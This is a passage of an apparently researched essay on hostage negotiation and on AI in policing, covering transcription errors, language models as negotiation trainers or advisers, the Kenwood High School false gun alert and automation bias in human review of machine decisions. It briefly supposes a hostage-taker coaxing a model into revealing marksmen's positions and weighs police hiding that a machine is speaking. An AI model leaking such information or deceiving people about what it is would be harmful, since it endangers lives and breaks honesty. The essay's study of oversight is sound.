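In September 1972 eight Palestinian gunmen broke into the Israeli team's quarters at the Munich Olympics, killed two people and took nine more hostage. All nine died in a gunfight between the gunmen and the police, who were unprepared for the attack, according to the Police Executive Research Forum (2021). The New York Police Department considered its own city a probable target and wrote a plan for negotiating with hostage-takers (Louden, 2019). Before that, its officers had improvised, "often disastrously", according to the NYPD's *Talk to Me*. Harvey Schlossberg, a police officer and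 clinical psychologist, supplied the theory. Frank Bolz, a lieutenant with tactical experience, became the negotiating unit's first commander. Its first class of negotiators graduated in April 1973.

Their method is called containment and negotiation. Police seal off the place so that the hostage-taker can't leave or seize more people, and then someone talks to him for as long as it takes. Schlossberg had in mind a criminal who gets caught in the act and panics. In an old recording that Kaste (2022) played on American public radio, he explained that once the panic eases, the man may see that he has choices other than escaping or killing a hostage.

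An early test of negotiation came in January 1973, when four robbers entered a sporting-goods shop in Brooklyn to steal guns. They killed one officer and wounded two in a three-hour shootout, then took 11 people hostage. The siege lasted 47 hours. Talking did not directly free the last hostages, but the wait gave them a chance to escape over the roof, and the gunmen then surrendered.

*Hostage Negotiation*, a paper in the CIA's archive, argues for talking first. It lists four alternatives: demanding surrender, using tear gas or other chemicals, ordering a marksman to fire, and storming the building. Police who start by negotiating can still turn to any of these, but after an assault or a shot they may be unable to go back to talking. The paper also warns that a marksman may hit the wrong person.

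### Who talks and who decides

At a siege, the negotiators recommend a strategy and the commander decides, while the tactical team contains the building and prepares to go in. In the FBI's *Crisis Negotiation* (2007), John Flood, then head of the bureau's negotiators, called this a parallel application of force and said that talks make the tactical team's work less risky. One primary negotiator usually does the speaking, with at least one backup, according to Police1's *Hostage negotiations*.

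Keeping the negotiator out of command helps because, without the power to grant a demand, she can truthfully say that she has to ask. Asking uses up time, and any refusal can come from somebody else.

Two FBI agents, Dwayne Fuselier and Gary Noesner, advised negotiators in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1990) to listen more than they talk, be as honest as possible, avoid tricks, never set a deadline and never say "no". They also advised against offering anything, swapping a negotiator for a captive, calling the captives hostages or drawing attention to them.

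The FBI later arranged the work into five steps, which *Crisis Hostage Negotiation* calls the Behavioral Change Stairway: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and a change of behaviour. A later version is called the behavioural influence stairway. In the café, the steps might go like this:

1. **Listening.** The gunman says that the court has one hour to free his brother. The negotiator neither accepts the hour nor disputes it. "You want your brother out," she says, and waits. He tells her that the trial took twenty minutes.
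2. **Empathy.** "It sounds as if nobody let him speak, and you're furious about it," she says. He says that she is the first person to understand that.
3. **Rapport.** The hour passes without either of them mentioning it. He has started to use her first name, and he tells her that he hasn't slept for two days.
4. **Influence.** "People will listen to you about your brother if everyone in there is all right," she says. "Is anyone ill?"
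5. **Change of behaviour.** He says that one woman has asthma, and after some discussion he lets her leave.

Negotiators do not always follow this order. *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes a revised stairway that puts trust between rapport and influence. In the model, negotiators must complete each step before starting the next, but van der Klok reports that experienced negotiators have sometimes influenced people sooner.

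Grubb's *Effective Police Negotiation* (2023) explains why calming someone down might help. Strong emotion impairs working memory, and in experiments anxious people chose an option without considering all the alternatives. A frightened gunman may therefore be unable to weigh a good offer. But Grubb says that nobody has yet validated a model of effective negotiation on real incidents. Much of the supporting research comes from laboratories and psychiatric wards rather than hostage incidents.

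### How often it works

The most often quoted figure is 95 percent, which Miller gives as the share of hostage crises that containment and negotiation resolve without the death of a hostage or hostage-taker. *Hostage Situations and Domestic Violence* cites a textbook's range of 80 to 95 percent for a method that police use in many kinds of crisis.

Negotiators rarely deal with hostage-takers, so their overall success rate can be much higher than their success rate in hostage-takings. Grubb cites an FBI figure that 90 percent of incidents involved no hostages, and a study of Scotland in which 59 percent involved someone threatening to harm himself. Irish police negotiators dealt with 103 people in 2025 who had barricaded themselves in, usually at home, and threatened violence to themselves or others, according to the Irish Examiner's *Males account for most barricade incidents, but females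 increasingly involved* (2026). If, for example, nine in ten incidents involve no hostages and 98 percent of those end well, an overall success rate of 95 percent would mean that only 68 percent of hostage-takings end well.

The largest source of data is the FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System, or HOBAS. In 2007 it held about 5,000 incidents, and Flood said that police had resolved fewer than one in five by tactical means alone. By 2020 it held more than 9,000. Neller and colleagues (2021) analysed 7,216 of them in *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* and described problems with the data. Police forces choose whether to report an incident, so the collection may not be typical, and it probably contains many gaps and coding errors. It also covers only incidents in which somebody negotiated, so it cannot show what would have happened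 if police had stormed the building at once or waited in silence.

More recently, Pace, Benning and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studied what was associated with success in the FBI's incidents from 1982 to 2023. Talks were more likely to succeed if a trained negotiator started them, and less likely if police used a bullhorn. Violence after the start of an incident was more likely where the commander routinely trained with the tactical team. These are correlations. Police may use a bullhorn because the person inside won't answer the phone, in which case that silence explains the failure. It is easier to believe that trained negotiators help talks succeed, but they may also arrive first at slower, calmer incidents.

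### When hostages die

Brian Jenkins, who led research on terrorism at RAND, told PBS NewsHour (2014) that about 80 percent of hostages who are killed die during the rescue. Writers on negotiation often link figures like this to *Numbered Lives* (Jenkins, Johnson and Ronfeldt, 1977), which examined 77 international hostage episodes. But Jenkins's summary of that study in *Rand's Research on Terrorism* (1977) is mostly about the captors, who ran little risk of death or capture, usually got at least part of what they demanded, and had a good chance of escaping punishment even when governments refused. The episodes date from 1968 to 1975, and many were kidnappings of diplomats in which police often did not know where the captives were.

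*Hostage Negotiation* puts the share of deaths that happen during an assault at 12 percent, a very different figure. It counts everyone who died, not only hostages. Assaults often kill hostage-takers, so including them should raise the share, and the difference in definition therefore doesn't explain the gap. The two figures may come from different periods and kinds of incident, and neither is reliable enough to use in planning a rescue.

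Even if the 80 percent figure were reliable, it would measure the share of hostage deaths that occur during rescues, not the risk of a rescue. Suppose that ten of 1,000 hostages die, eight of them during rescues. If police tried to rescue 400 hostages, 2 percent of those 400 died, but if they tried to rescue only 40, 20 percent died. Police also tend to attempt a rescue when the captor has begun killing or seems about to, so some of the hostages who died during rescues would have died anyway.

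### What the talks reveal

Negotiation also helps police tell hostage-takers from hostages, which cameras fail to do. Corrections1, a trade site for prison staff, lists identifying targets, assessing threats and gaining time to prepare among the tactical advantages of negotiation. The woman with asthma can tell police that one man came in with the shotgun and that he made the waiter hold the second gun. She may also know where everyone is sitting. An offer of food can give police a head count, because the gunman has to say how many sandwiches he wants. If he lets the waiter speak on the phone, police can match a voice to a name.

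The FBI guidelines advise against dwelling on the captives, so officers have to gather this information without making them seem more valuable to the hostage-taker. "Does anyone need medicine?" is therefore a better question than "Who have you got in there?" Witnesses can also be wrong or frightened, and one may be an accomplice, so police need to check each account against the others.

Knowing people's names also makes the software more useful. In the earlier invented example, with 21 people in the café, the software flagged 90 percent of gunmen and 5 percent of captives, so a flagged person was the gunman only 47 percent of the time. Suppose police learn from talks, released captives and the staff rota that 18 of the 21 are definitely customers or staff. They can then use the software on only the other three. If one of those is the gunman, the same error rates give an average of 0.9 correct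 flags and 0.1 wrong ones, so a flagged person is the gunman 90 percent of the time. That figure holds only if the two remaining captives are no harder to classify than the rest. If one of them is the armed waiter, police still need the witness.

Negotiation can also help with surrender, which Sparrow considered very hard for a machine to recognise. The gunman in the café has no agreed signal for surrender, but a negotiator can arrange one with him. She tells him to leave the shotgun on the counter, come out by the front door and keep both hands above his head, and she tells the marksman to expect this. Miller counts the surrender among the most dangerous moments of a siege, along with the first 15 to 45 minutes and any assault, because everyone is tense and may fail to coordinate. An agreed plan makes sudden movements less likely and easier to interpret.

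### When talking fails

Negotiation takes time, so it is the wrong response to someone who is killing people. Good Morning America's *How law enforcement tactics differ for active shooters* describes the Uvalde school shooting, where a commander allegedly told officers to treat an active shooter as a barricaded person. A siege can also turn back into a shooting. The Combating Terrorism Center interviewed a former FBI tactical officer, James Gagliano, about standoffs in Sydney, Paris and Orlando that all ended in assaults. Gagliano said that a rescue depends on speed, surprise, overwhelming force and a way in that cannot fail. Talks may give rescuers time to prepare that way in, but they can lose the surprise if the captor senses an assault coming.

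People who intend to kill and then die are harder to recognise. Fuselier and two other FBI agents, Clinton Van Zandt and Frederick Lanceley, described three cases in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1991), all from the same few weeks of 1989. In each, a man held a relative or former partner, police negotiated for hours, and both captor and captive died. None of the men made a demand that police could trade for the captive's release. Manny Cabano, who held a woman he had lived with in a Texas courthouse, asked for two soft drinks and a chance to make a statement to the media. The agents concluded that such captives should be called intended homicides rather than hostages, because the captor doesn't want anything from a third party.

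A successful negotiation is not a safe guide to the next one, even when the hostage-taker and the officer are the same. In 1974 Jimmy Hyams held his second wife and her children for 13 hours before an officer talked him into surrendering. In 1989 he shot his 18-year-old daughter Lisa at their home in Mastic, New York, and held off the police for more than seven hours. He phoned the same officer during the standoff. Lisa bled to death while he kept telling officers that she was alive and that he was looking after her.

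The agents proposed warning signs, including earlier violence against the captive, talk of suicide, giving away possessions and a lack of real demands. The signs are plausible, but the agents chose their three cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often the same signs appear in sieges that end well. The agents also mention John Delay, a Kentucky father who threatened to kill his wife, his son, a social worker and himself in 1990, but gave up after about three hours. They advised commanders to ask whether an assault is necessary, worth the risk and acceptable.

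A political motive is a weaker warning sign than many officers assume. Fuselier and Noesner argued that some hostage-takers who are willing to die for a cause do not want to, and may change their minds after days without sleep or support. Negotiators had persuaded such people that they had made their point and that killing would only discredit it. But Jenkins told PBS in 2014 that jihadist groups had become more willing to murder their captives, especially Americans and Britons.

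Negotiators can't build rapport with someone who won't speak to them. The man in the Sacramento garage did not respond to anyone, and in the Lindt siege Monis made his demands through his hostages.

### Phones, robots and transcripts

A robot can at least deliver a phone to a hostage-taker without putting an officer in range. Police have long used throw phones, which are phones in a tough case that officers toss or carry inside. EBSCO describes them as a secure line between negotiator and hostage-taker. Many also contain a hidden microphone. In April 2015, police in San Jose, California, sent a robot with a phone and a pizza to a man with a knife who was threatening to jump from a bridge, and he gave himself up.

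Police could use a camera on the same robot to check what the captor says. If one had got into the house in Mastic, officers might have seen that Lisa Hyams was dying, which would have given them a strong reason to go in. But her father had already fired at police and could have shot the robot or mistaken it for an assault.

Police in Dallas killed a man with a robot after hours of negotiation, so anyone who remembers it has good reason to refuse a robot that is supposedly bringing a phone. If police want people to accept robots as messengers, they may have to stop using them as weapons, or at least use unmistakably different-looking machines for the two jobs.

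Software can also transcribe and translate the calls. One of the three men in the 1991 article, Dang Cha Xiong, spoke no English, and finding a Hmong interpreter at midnight must be hard in most cities. A live transcript would let the commander read what the gunman said instead of relying on a summary, and software could list every demand and promise and when it was made.

However, transcripts can contain phrases that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription program, and found invented phrases in about 1 percent of its transcripts. Some 38 percent of these phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented phrases were more common in recordings with long pauses, and negotiators pause on purpose. At that rate, a siege with 1,000 recorded snippets of speech would produce about ten invented phrases,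 around four of them harmful. Newer software is probably better, but a commander who reads a threat in a transcript should still listen to the recording before acting on it.

### Models as trainers and advisers

Police negotiators train by practising on people who play the hostage-taker. These exercises take staff time, so officers may get few of them. A language model can play a frightened robber at any hour, and a different one the next day. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh et al., 2024) describes a program that lets people practise a conflict with a simulated opponent and shows them how other replies might have turned out. In the study, 40 people then argued live with an actor. Those who had trained on the program used 67 percent fewer confrontational tactics than those who had studied the same theory in a lecture, and twice as many cooperative ones.

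The effect is large, but it comes from a small experiment on everyday conflicts. A simulated gunman may also be easier to win over than a real one, because developers train language models to be agreeable. Negotiators who practised only on such a model could learn to expect success too soon.

Statistics can inform decisions as well as training. Neller and colleagues built two scoring tools from the FBI's incidents, one to predict whether a siege would end in negotiation or surrender and the other to predict violence after it began. Both performed acceptably on incidents that the researchers had not used to build them. *Predictive Modeling Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, a study of 534 incidents in Quebec, takes a similar approach with 18 features of the person and the situation, and presents the result as an aid to commanders. A score could help a commander who has decided that everything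 is going well, as commanders at the Lindt café did, by giving them a reason to reconsider. It would be less useful for deciding whether to storm the building, because a tool built from past sieges also reflects how police behaved in them.

A language model could monitor the call and send notes to the negotiator. It might flag that the gunman has mentioned his mother three times or that a demand has gone unanswered for forty minutes. Backup negotiators already do this, but they get tired and have to change shifts. There appears to be no public trial of such a system in a real siege, so it is unclear whether the notes would help or distract the negotiator.

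### Could a model do the talking?

Some evidence suggests that a language model could do parts of a negotiator's job well. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. Without those details it did about as well as people. In four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), 556 participants rated written replies to people's accounts of their experiences. They rated a language model's replies as more compassionate than those written by people, including trained crisis-line workers. Models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these studies. A model also never loses its temper, and it speaks many languages.

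Neither experiment resembles a siege. The debaters had nothing at stake, and the people who judged compassion were readers, not the people in distress. A gunman is also likely to ask whom he is talking to. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave more than 6,000 people replies written by a model. Those who were told that a person had written the replies found them more empathetic and supportive than those who knew the truth. Police who admit that the voice is a machine may therefore lose much of what made it effective, but hiding it breaks the rule about honesty, and a gunman who finds out may never believe them again.

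A model can also miss the intent behind a question. Moore and colleagues (2025) told several chatbots that the user had just lost his job, then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some listed bridges, missing the possible suicide risk. Later models may avoid that mistake, but people who want to die do not always say so. A hostage-taker also has good reason to test the model he is talking to, and might try to get it to reveal where the marksmen are.

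A human negotiator can't promise to free the brother or call off the tactical team, and a model could equally well reply that it has to ask. But somebody has to be responsible for whatever the model says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An airline can correct that kind of mistake for a few hundred dollars, but if a model tells the gunman that nobody will shoot him at the front door and the marksman hasn't been told, the gunman may be killed.

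A negotiator who makes the same promise can go to the commander and insist on it. She will also have to explain herself at an inquest. The gunman may know none of this, but he can ask for her word, and he has some reason to trust it, partly because she has something to lose by breaking it. A model has no career or reputation of its own to risk, so he would have to trust the police behind it, who are probably the people he trusts least.

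The case for using a model is probably strongest in the first half-hour, when Miller thinks panic is greatest and a trained negotiator may still be driving to the scene. The patrol officer who answers the gunman's first call may never have done this before. She would still do the talking, but a model in her earpiece could remind her not to set a deadline, suggest a question about who is ill and keep a list of the names she hears.

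## Whether human approval catches the machine's mistakes

The case for having machines report and people decide depends on people noticing when the machine is wrong. In October 2025, people at a school district near Baltimore noticed a machine's mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were eating Doritos while they waited outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A school camera filmed Allen with something in his hand near his hip, and Omnilert's software flagged it as a possible gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the pictures and forwarded the alert.

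Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06 the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7.23.

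According to the students' legal complaint, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen told a reporter that he had already put the empty packet in his pocket (Griffin, 2025). One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

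Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had passed on a cancelled alert. The Baltimore Banner, a local news site, reports that she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. She then tried to contact safety staff and spoke to police, who told her they had cleared the grounds. She noticed only afterwards that her colleagues had cancelled the alert.

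Smith had done part of a human reviewer's job by looking at the pictures before calling anyone. She may have thought she saw a gun, or been unsure and preferred to be safe. Either way, district procedure gave the decision to the central safety office and sent principals copies only for awareness.

The patrol officers knew less than she did. They were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which did not mention that the alert came from software, that the object was hard to make out, or that three people had already rejected the alert. With that information, they would have had good reason to look at Allen from a distance before drawing their guns.

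People still disagree about what the picture showed. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and image quality, but Allen, who says police showed him the picture, told The Baltimore Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips". The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, because the software looks for objects and takes no account of race. Allen is Black. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys. Software can have different error rates for different racial groups even without data on race, for instance because an object stands out differently against dark and light skin. To settle the question, the district would have to compare false alarms per student in each group.

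### What the Omnilert figures measure

Both sides can use two figures from the inspector general's report. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

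The second figure shows that an alert on its own was very weak evidence of an armed attacker. The students' lawsuit overstates the problem by treating the figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99 percent, since some of the alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has recognised the shape correctly, and a person should then find out that it is a toy.

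Neither figure measures how many real guns the system missed. A gun the software never flagged would not be among the 10,000 objects, and one the monitoring staff wrongly discarded would count towards the 96 percent. As Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) notes, Omnilert's system at Antioch High School gave no alert before the gunfire began, so that shooting would not have affected either figure.

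The figures also don't show how often the software raised a false alarm per camera. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total over two years was 3,000, the software must have flagged about 75,000 objects before the monitoring staff filtered them. With the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be roughly one flag per camera every three months. Because guns are so rare in schools, nearly all of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it seldom flags anything.

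On the same assumption, the central safety office would have seen about four alerts a day, and each of the district's 165 schools would have had one about every six weeks. The central reviewers therefore got far more practice at recognising false alarms than any principal did.

The Kenwood alert gave a 90 percent probability of a gun, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). If the software routinely scored its alerts that high, it was badly calibrated, though one score cannot establish that. Even so, a principal who sees "90 percent" and doesn't know how rarely these alerts are serious may reasonably be alarmed.

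Too many alerts can also have the opposite effect. Baltimore City's schools, a separate district, scan pupils at the entrance with a different system. The radio station WCBM reports that in a pilot the system processed about 14,000 entries each morning and raised an alert on about 30 percent, mostly for things like laptops and glasses cases. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 80 for each of the 53 scanners. The system detected no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. After checking thousands of glasses cases, a guard will expect the next alert to be another false alarm, and may wave through a pupil who has a gun.

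### Whether the system worked as designed

After the incident, Omnilert conceded a false positive but said, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the system had "operated as designed" because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*.

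They have a point about the software. Its designers expected it to flag harmless objects, and the district's reviewers corrected this error quickly. But Omnilert's own staff had reviewed the picture first and let it through, and the district allocated $560,000 a year for that monitoring. Even if the system worked as designed, part of the design was bad, because it included a message that was easy to miss on a phone.

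The district said administrators had received training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. Administrators and police received further training in November 2025. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but he did not give enough detail for others to judge them.

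On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials and police officers, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Students Sue Omnilert Over False AI Gun Alert*. They allege unreasonable searches, negligence and false imprisonment. They seek damages and a court order barring the county from using the system until it adopts adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

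### People who change their minds

Kenwood is an uncertain example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, because nobody knows how the principal would have judged the same video without an alert. Experiments can separate a person's own judgement from the machine's influence by recording what people think before and after they get the machine's advice.

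In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with more than 500 people. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each picture as an enemy or a civilian target. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which it was. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

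The robot's advice was random. Participants knew it could be wrong, and the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from drone strikes. When the robot disagreed, they still reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers only about half the time. When the robot agreed, they became more confident.

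That is alarming, but people in the task had only a faint memory to go on, and someone who barely remembers a picture has some reason to listen to another observer. An operator who can replay the video should be harder to mislead. The study more closely matches the situation of an officer who glimpses a figure at a window and then hears that software has identified the figure as the hostage-taker.

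In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most susceptible to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave some of them advice that the participants believed came from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on how the software works could therefore make some officers trust it more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

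Doctors have more training and more at stake, but a machine's mistakes can mislead them too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with planted errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given sound advice.

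### When the advice helps

The best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have measured both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice on much the same task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent.

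But AI helped radiologists in a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that screening with AI support detected 81 percent of cancers, compared with 74 percent for the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The rate of false alarms was the same. The Swedish radiologists used a system that was usually right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had set theirs to give wrong answers in 12 of the 40 test cases.

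AI advice can improve people's judgements overall while making some of them worse. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

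*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the machine, and to hurt where the machine was better. Human review is therefore most promising for judgements that people still make better than machines, which in late 2026 seem to include who is threatening whom.

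Software can raise an officer's overall accuracy while making her less likely to recognise an armed captive such as the waiter. Suppose she judges armed people correctly 80 percent of the time without help, 95 percent of the time with correct advice and 50 percent of the time with wrong advice. In the earlier example of 95 gunmen and five armed captives, software that labels everyone a hostage-taker would raise her accuracy from 80 to about 93 percent. But she would recognise only two or three of the five captives, compared with four without the software. A police force that tested only overall accuracy would conclude that the software had made its officers' decisions safer.

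### Fifteen seconds and six hours

Every remote decision takes time, because the camera has to send its picture, the operator has to look at it and decide, and the machine has to receive the command and act. The table compares two invented cases. In one, the pilot of a school drone tries to stop an attacker within 15 seconds of the alarm, the time in which Mithril Defense hopes to reach him. In the other, police at a siege use a camera in the room to check one person thoroughly.

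| Step | School drone | Check during a siege |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the alarm and flying there | 11 seconds | none |
| Video delay | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Looking | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Asking the negotiator and witnesses | none | 3 minutes |
| Deciding | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Sending the command and acting | 0.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Total | 15 seconds | about 5 minutes |

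The pilot gets three seconds to look and decide, although he can use some of the flight to study the corridor. In a six-hour siege, police could make the five-minute check about 70 times.

Those hours help only if police use them to work out who is who, because the decision to fire may still come in the last few seconds. When a gunman who has been talking since noon suddenly aims at a captive, there is no time for a five-minute check. If police already know that the waiter is a captive and where he is sitting, the operator only has to confirm that nobody has changed places.

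Even an operator who responds quickly is approving a picture that is out of date. Suppose the video is 0.3 seconds old, the operator takes half a second to press the button, and the machine needs 0.7 seconds to act. The shot then comes 1.5 seconds after the moment shown in the picture she approved. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about two metres in that time, enough for a captive to step in front of the gunman. The gunman could also have dropped his weapon and raised his hands. One sensible safeguard would be software that cancels the shot if anyone has moved into the way since the operator approved it, but cannot approve a shot itself.

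In war, people have approved attacks under similar pressure. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a neighbouring battery to contact headquarters. The ministry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

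Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers' check could not reveal that the program had marked the wrong man.

Kenwood, however, had plenty of time. The reviewers needed two minutes, and another 17 passed before the first officer arrived.

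### What makes approval a real check

In the invented example from the beginning, software flags 90 gunmen and 100 captives over a hundred incidents. If an operator reviews each flag and judges 90 percent of each group correctly, she approves 81 gunmen and ten captives, which raises the share of correct flags from 47 to 89 percent. If she instead accepts the software's answer 60 percent of the time and judges the rest as accurately as before, she approves 86 gunmen and 64 captives, so only 57 percent of the approvals are correct. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second would expose more than six times as many captives to being shot.

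The operator can do as well as in the first case only if she has evidence the software lacks, such as a negotiator's report that the gunman ordered the waiter to hold the gun.

It helps to ask the operator for her opinion before she sees the software's. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge whether defendants were guilty, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice misled people more when they received it before forming their own judgement. Police could apply this by showing the operator the plain video and asking her who is holding whom, then revealing the software's labels. If her answer and the labels disagree, nobody should fire until someone has found out why, unless a captive is about to die.

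Training needs to include the machine's mistakes, because an operator who has never seen the software fail has little reason to doubt it. The doctors in Pakistan had learned how to use AI and still followed planted errors. Airports insert artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, which keeps the staff alert and measures how many they miss. Police could do the same in exercises by feeding operators false labels, such as "gunman" for an armed hostage, and recording how often they object.

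The operator must also be free to refuse. If she has to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or if her commander asks why she keeps overruling an expensive system, she will learn to approve. The default also matters, because if the machine fires unless she objects within ten seconds, a dropped connection or a moment's distraction counts as consent. If the machine needs her approval to fire, the same failure leaves the gunman alive. He may then kill a captive, but the failure does not cause the machine to shoot one.

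Adding reviewers makes a mistaken armed response less likely if all of them must approve it, but more likely if any one of them can set it off. At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Suppose any of them could set off an armed response, and each had a 2 percent chance of misreading the alert or overlooking its cancellation. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would make such a mistake was 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. If two designated reviewers both had to approve, the chance of a mistaken response would be 0.02², or one in 2,500. The inspector general sensibly recommended that the district review how many people get the alerts.

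The Kenwood reviewers had the time, practice and authority to cancel the alert, but the cancellation had no effect on anyone who missed the message. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page proposes that systems log cancellations automatically with police dispatchers, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. The committee represents the students, but the measures are cheap and Omnilert's defenders could support them too. Any one of these measures might have stopped the patrol cars or at least made the officers more careful.

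At a siege, an order cancelling permission to fire may have only seconds to reach a marksman, and he may not hear it, like the two soldiers in Gaza who missed the order to hold fire. It would be safer for permission to expire after a few seconds unless the commander renewed it, so that a soldier or machine that lost contact would stop by default. But a jammed or faulty radio could then prevent the shot that would have saved a captive. A human marksman can keep his existing authority to fire if he sees a life in immediate danger, but a machine that needs approval for every shot would have to hold fire.
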